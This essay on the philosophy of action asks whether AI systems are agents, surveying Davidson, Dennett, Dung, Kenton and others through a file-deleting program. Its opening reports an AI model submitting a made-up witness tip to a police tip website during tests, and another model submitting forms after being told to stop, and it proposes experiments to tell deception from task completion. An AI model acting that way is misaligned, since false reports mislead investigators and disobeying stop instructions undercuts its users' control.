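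The model filled in a form with a message written as if by a witness who recalled seeing a person "matching the description" near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page didn't describe a suspect. The model left the optional name and contact fields blank. Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, and Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the police then found it in their records, marked as spam.

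Anthropic wrote in its report of 9 October that, based on the transcript, the model seemed to be creating example content and not trying to deceive anyone, but that further analysis might change this view. The police objected that the model had presented something it had made up as a witness's statement. Both could be right, because what the model did may be intentional under only some descriptions.

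| Description | When it would be intentional | A test that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out an example task | If the model was settled on completing the task and this guided its steps | Block the form and see whether it finds another way to complete the task |
| Submitting a form | If submission was part of its plan | Specify that filling in the form is enough, and see whether it still submits it |
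| Sending the police a tip | If it registered that the form was live and who would receive it | Make this explicit on the page, and see whether it still submits the form |
| Deceiving the police | If misleading them was its goal or a means to it | Vary whether the police already know that the tip is only an example |

If the model was intentionally doing anything, such as carrying out an example task, then sending the false tip was its action by Davidson's test, even if it didn't mean to send false information, just as Hamlet didn't mean to kill Polonius. Deception would also require an intention to mislead. A model that was only producing sample text should submit the tip just as often when the police knew that it was an example. If it submitted the tip less often in that case, misleading them would seem to be part of its aim. Researchers would have to try several wordings, because the wording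 mattered so much in the trading experiment.

Another incident in Anthropic's report shows why "submitting a form" and "completing a task" must be kept separate as descriptions of an action. In a different evaluation, Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission. It submitted forms several times anyway because, according to Search Engine Journal, it expected another confirmation page. If that is correct, the model may have meant to go to the next page and submitted the form by mistake, like Davidson's officer who presses a button to call for tea and fires a torpedo. In Philadelphia the model was not told to stop, so this kind of mistake is a less likely explanation.

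Asking the model afterwards why it sent the tip would provide weak evidence, since models can accept planted words as their own and invent reasons for them. A better test would restart the model just before it submitted the form, with the page edited to state that detectives read every message. If it stopped, it probably hadn't registered that it was sending a tip to real investigators. If it went ahead, researchers would still have to find out whether it was ignoring that fact or acting on it.

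## 2021 to 2026: other tests, and what follows if the account fails for humans

The experiments suggested for the Philadelphia tip make sense only if agency depends on what a system registers and intends. But Facal (2026) observes in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* that AI researchers often describe agents without presupposing subjectivity or much moral responsibility, whereas philosophers usually expect more. Several writers have proposed ways to recognise an agent without first settling whether it has beliefs.

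### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, or rule for choosing what to do in each situation, if its actions came to have different effects. The definition is based on Dennett's idea that reasons move agents. It separates the work of agents from lucky results, such as a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock would have been no bigger if the pipe had been wider.

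Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

- (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.7

The second term covers the times when the mouse slides left and finds the cheese there. If it tries to go left, its chance of getting the cheese is only 0.3. Suppose experimenters then start putting the cheese mostly on the left, and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. If it switches to going left, its choice depends on where the cheese is likely to be, which is evidence that it was going right to get the cheese. It should also change direction if the ice gets so bad that it usually slides the wrong way.

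The same method can distinguish means from ends. The file-deleting program may be freeing space only so that a backup can run. If so, when experimenters change the setup so that the backup no longer depends on space, the program's choices should stop depending on whether deletion frees space. Experimenters can therefore check the order of means and ends that Anscombe found by asking "Why?"

A thermostat that has already been built fails the test. If somebody rewires a heater to cool the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They say the same about most systems that learn from rewards, since the training process passes the test even though the finished system fails because its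 policy is fixed.

This is an odd result for the thermostat, because the engineers seem to be doing all the adapting. The language-model agent's weights don't change while it works either, but it can respond to what it reads. Suppose the manager mentions that deleted files go to a folder on the same disk, so deleting them frees no space. If the program then empties that folder or moves files to another disk, it has adapted without retraining, and it passes on its own.

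Passing shows that the behaviour didn't match the goal by luck, much as sensitivity to the agent's intention distinguished Davidson's climber from someone letting go on purpose. It doesn't show what does the adapting, because a vast stored list of responses to every possible change would also pass. A realist about mental states will therefore treat a pass as evidence of agency but still want to know what produced the behaviour.

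### Frames of reference

Kenton and colleagues admit that their results depend on which variables an experimenter includes. If the experimenter's model leaves out the backup, freeing space will look like the program's final goal. In another example, the same learning system appears as two agents in a detailed model and one in a coarser one.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that deciding whether any system is an agent requires arbitrary choices. They divide the minimal account that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed in 2009 into four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue the goal. They argue that applying each condition requires such a choice. When a person uses a stick, for example, we could draw the boundary around the person alone or include the stick. A program that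 follows one fixed rule is adaptive if any change in its output counts as adapting, but not if only a change in the rule counts.

Goals are the most important case. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°C could have the goal of setting it to 20°C, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everybody that it is a rock. Any behaviour even fits the trivial hypothesis that every outcome is worth zero to the system, since no choice is then better or worse than any other. We need a further principle to exclude such goals. Abel and colleagues conclude that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a frame of reference, which includes that principle, and they leave open how to choose the frame.

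Even if we have to choose a frame, some choices can be better than others. A car's speed also depends on the frame of reference, but for enforcing a speed limit, the right frame is the road. The argument about goals also considers only a system's inputs and outputs, and a realist would reply that nothing inside the rock represents observers or what they believe.

Barandiaran and his co-authors required an agent to draw its own boundary. Longin (2020) gives a reason for this requirement in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*. If an agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would need another to draw its own, and so on without end.

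In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They examine a measure from Matt MacDermott and colleagues, which scores how well we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal as well as possible. Random choices get the lowest score. In the example of a mouse looking for cheese, Rajcic and Søgaard replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Wandering about then works as well as any other way of reaching the black hole, so we can't tell from the mouse's behaviour whether it was trying to get there.

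They also ask what a mouse wants when it runs to the cheese. It might want that piece, any piece, or just not to be hungry. A tennis player might likewise want to win, or to win by a certain margin. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any attempt measures only how well a formal model fits a system.

Machines' goals are certainly vague, but so are people's. The clerk may never have considered whether to free ten gigabytes or twenty, but that doesn't mean the goal of freeing some space exists only in somebody's model of the clerk. Offering the clerk a bigger disk would still show whether the goal was space or tidiness.

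### A profile instead of a yes or no

Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024) rates systems on five dimensions rather than looking for a single test. The file-deleting program would score roughly as follows.

| Dimension | The least that counts | The file-deleting program |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Ascribing goals to it helps us predict or understand it | Passes |
| Autonomy | It can start its own behaviour | Low, since it waits for an instruction, though it then chooses its own steps |
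| Efficacy | It affects the world without somebody else doing the work | Passes, but scores lower if a person supervises or corrects it |
| Planning | It has learned to do things now for the sake of later results | Passes |
| Intentionality | It has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons | Disputed |

Goal-directedness is the threshold for being an agent at all. Bacteria and chess programs pass, but a pocket calculator doesn't, because it doesn't keep seeking out or maintaining any state. A system is goal-directed in a more demanding sense if it weighs the likely results of its actions instead of repeating whatever has worked before. Psychologists test animals for this by training them to press a lever for food and then making the food unappealing to them. An animal that promptly presses less seems to have been pressing to get the food, while one acting from habit keeps pressing. If the manager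 mentioned the bigger disk halfway through the job, that would be a similar test for the program.

On Dung's account, one system is more of an agent than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. A cat starts things by itself and the program doesn't, but the program can probably make longer plans, so neither is more of an agent than the other.

Dung takes the threshold from Dennett, as does Ward (2025) in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*. Ward says that a system has agency to the extent that it is useful to describe it in terms of beliefs and goals, and treats this as essentially equivalent to adapting robustly, in a range of general environments, to achieve coherent goals. But such a description can be useful even when a system lacks this adaptability. For example, we predict a chess program very well by ascribing goals to it, but it can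 only play chess. Ward found the evidence about language models inconclusive, partly because irrelevant details of a prompt can change what they do.

Efficacy is the least convincing of Dung's dimensions. Dung accepts that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, have less agency on this dimension. Their illness has reduced what they can bring about, but it is less clear that they are less capable of acting. The last dimension contains the original dispute, since a realist and a follower of Dennett could agree on every other score and still disagree about whether the program has beliefs. Dung also assumes from the start that artificial systems could be agents, because an account that ruled them out couldn't describe the differences between them. This assumption is sensible for a research tool, but it isn't evidence that any of these systems are agents.

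Longin had proposed a graded account for a related reason, arguing that the standard theory excludes every existing AI system and that the minimal account admits all of them. The second claim is doubtful, because Longin says that a minimal agent must generate its own norms but then accepts goals supplied by programmers as meeting this condition.

### Agency by law and by attribution

In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (August 2026), Fourie asks what type of agent an AI system might be. Fourie classifies agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight types, and considers three of them conventional, three contested and two controversial. The conventional types include individual, legal, human agents, such as an adult who signs a contract, and collective, legal, non-human agents, such as a corporation. The file-deleting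 program could only be an individual, non-human agent, which is controversial whether the agency is legal or moral.

The typology is meant to let people discuss legal agency for machines without claiming that machines are moral agents. Fourie suggests that legal agency might be useful when nobody can trace a system's action to a particular human decision. It would supplement the responsibility of developers and owners.

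This typology sorts agents without explaining what makes something an agent. Fourie defines legal agency as the ability of legal persons to change rights and duties *through actions*, so lawmakers would still need to say which of the program's outputs are its actions. The typology also has no obvious place for a dog that steals a sausage. The dog has done something, but it isn't a moral agent, and most legal systems don't treat it as a legal one. Fourie discusses Anscombe and Davidson under moral agency, although their theories apply just as well to actions with no moral importance.

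Lawmakers could stipulate what counts as the program's action. Some writers think all agency depends on something similar. Tollon, in *Artificial Systems* (2023), argues that we ascribe agency, rather than discover it "out there" in the world, because we want to know who is responsible. Tollon therefore thinks we should ask why we care whether machines are agents.

In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Timaite and Castelle reach a similar view through sociology and linguistic anthropology. They treat agency as combining flexibility and accountability. Flexibility means that an agent controls and composes its behaviour and anticipates how others will react. Accountability means that others can praise or blame the agent or demand reasons from it, and that it has entitlements and obligations. They compared six definitions of agents from AI research in the 1990s. All six included control and composition,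 but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's included any kind of accountability.

On this view, language models are agents only for people who treat them as agents. Timaite and Castelle suggest asking users of AI agents whether they would blame one for failing, and whether they consider it truly answerable for what it does. They also ask whether anyone would give an AI agent a gift and expect one in return.

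Timaite and Castelle warn against "agency washing", in which companies avoid liability by attributing what their products do to AI agents. The warning is reasonable but hard to reconcile with their theory. Under that theory, if a company persuaded everyone to hold the file-deleting program accountable, the program would be an agent and the company's claim would be true. They could answer that we shouldn't treat it as accountable, and they do point out that blame seems pointless when current models can't go on learning from it. But that reply relies on a fact about the models, while their theory makes agency depend on how people treat them.

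This view also risks circularity, because holding someone accountable is itself something people do. If the clerk is an agent only because colleagues treat the clerk as one, what makes the colleagues agents? A social theorist can reply that people give each other this status all at once, as they jointly make coins into money. But people can make coins into money only because they can already do things such as accept a coin as payment. Behdadi and Munthe's proposal avoids this difficulty, since they ask how we should treat machines without claiming that our answer creates agents.

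### The argument from parity

Hardly anyone in these debates doubts that the clerk can delete a file, although philosophers dispute every major assumption in the standard theory's explanation of how. Longin notes that most of what people do each day is automatic, and doubts that even human beings always fit the theory. In 2019 Tollon had made a similar complaint against the machine-ethics version. These doubts suggest an argument from parity:

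1. Human beings are agents.
2. Nobody has proved that human beings meet the standard theory's conditions, such as having inner states with content that cause their movements in the right way.
3. So something can be an agent even though nobody has proved that it meets those conditions.
4. So the lack of proof that a machine meets them does not show that the machine is not an agent.

The argument seems sound, and it defeats some common reasons for excluding machines. Johnson and Verdicchio (2019) describe a traditional distinction between behaviour that mental states produce, such as a person saying it is time to go, and behaviour that material causes can explain, such as an alarm clock going off. If we exclude the program because material causes explain everything it does, we would have to exclude the person too, because nobody has shown that the person's words lack a material explanation.

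The parity argument works against Johnson's requirement of freedom, because nobody has proved that people have that kind of freedom, but not against Himma's requirement of consciousness, because people plainly are conscious. Anyone who wants to count an unconscious machine as an agent needs a different argument, such as Semler's argument that agency doesn't require consciousness. Parity also doesn't help against positive evidence that a machine fails a condition. If experiments showed that no representation of disk space in the program influenced the delete command, we would have a good reason to deny that the program deleted the file to free space.

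A stronger argument would replace the second premise with the claim that people *fail* to meet the conditions. The standard theory would then be false, and failing to meet its conditions would not rule out agency. But the criticisms show only that the conditions are open to dispute.

Even a sound parity argument only removes an objection to counting machines as agents. It gives no reason to count them as agents, and it removes the same objection for thermostats and acid. A similar point applies to painkillers. Doctors gave people aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it relieves pain, so in 1960 it would have been unreasonable to reject a new painkiller merely because nobody knew how it worked. But it would have been just as unreasonable to infer that the new drug worked. The evidence for aspirin was that patients felt better, and a new drug would have needed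 evidence of its own.

It also doesn't follow that people are not agents. Aspirin would have gone on curing headaches if someone had refuted the leading theory of how it works in 1960. If reasons turn out not to be causes, we can still turn to the accounts that Sehon, Hornsby and Anscombe's followers give of what the clerk did. We are more certain that the clerk deleted the file than of any of these theories. But if people's plans never made any difference to what they later did, we would have to doubt that people act, and not just doubt a theory of action. The research on intentions since Libet comes nowhere near showing this.

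If the standard theory is wrong about which inner states matter, a better theory might pick out different inner features from the ones Davidson chose, but it could hardly ignore them all. Any theory has to distinguish Pears's gunman, whose finger the lightning moved, from one who squeezes the trigger. The two movements can look exactly alike, so the difference must lie in how they came about. The same is true of two programs that print the same explanation for a deletion, if the stated reason guided one program's deletion and the other program generated the reason afterwards.

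### Whether people set the standard

A critic of parity can object that it treats people and machines as candidates for the same test. We learn words such as "try" and "on purpose" largely from what people do. Wittgenstein remarked that we can't say that the standard metre in Paris is a metre long or that it isn't, because we measure other things against it. Perhaps human beings are similarly the standard for agency. If so, we wouldn't need to prove that humans are agents, but we would have to show that a machine is sufficiently like them.

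This explains well why the first premise needs no theory to support it, and why machines need evidence that people don't. But pointing to people as examples of agents doesn't tell us which human features a machine must share. A child who learns the word "clock" from clocks with hands can apply it to a digital one, because both tell the time. Someone who learns the word "gold" from wedding rings can't correctly apply it to pyrite, even if it looks similar, because it's made of something else. The standard theory makes agents more like clocks, since its clauses concern what causes what, while a theory that required living tissue would make them more like gold.

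A word can have seemingly clear examples and still apply to nothing. People once thought particular women were obviously witches, but none of them were, because a witch had to have magical powers. Similarly, if an agent had to start a chain of causes from nothing, people might turn out not to be agents. The ordinary idea of action doesn't seem to require this. A manager who asks whether a clerk deleted a file on purpose wants to know whether it was an accident.

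Dung finds it implausible that a machine could match a human in both behaviour and functional organisation and still not be an agent. That seems right, but the language-model agent is nowhere near such a match, so we have to rely on experiments much more when we study it than when we study other people.

### The file-deleting program under each theory

We can't tell from parity which theory of agency is correct, and the theories disagree about the program. The verdicts below are for a capable program of late 2026 that lists the folders, picks an old file, deletes it and checks the disk. Every row concerns whether the program acts at all, except the last, which concerns moral agency.

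| Theory | What would settle the case | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Standard theory, read realistically | Whether states that represent the file and the goal of freeing space cause and guide the delete command, and respond to new information as beliefs and intentions do | Open, but leaning towards yes for such a simple job |
| Intentional stance | Whether ascribing beliefs and goals to the program predicts what it does when the circumstances change | Yes for this job, though less certainly if we require the robustness that Ward describes |
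| Agent causation | Whether the program itself causes the deletion, and not merely states and events within it | Probably no, but no known experiment could settle this for the program or for the clerk |
| Anscombean view | Whether the program's own grasp of the task holds the steps together, so that it treats a wrong deletion as a mistake to put right | Open |
| Minimal agency | Whether the program maintains itself and acts by norms of its own | No, although Longin would disagree |
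| Machine-ethics version | For Johnson, whether the program freely forms an intending to act; for Himma, whether it is conscious, chooses freely and knows right from wrong | No for Johnson; no for Himma unless it is conscious, for which there is no agreed test |
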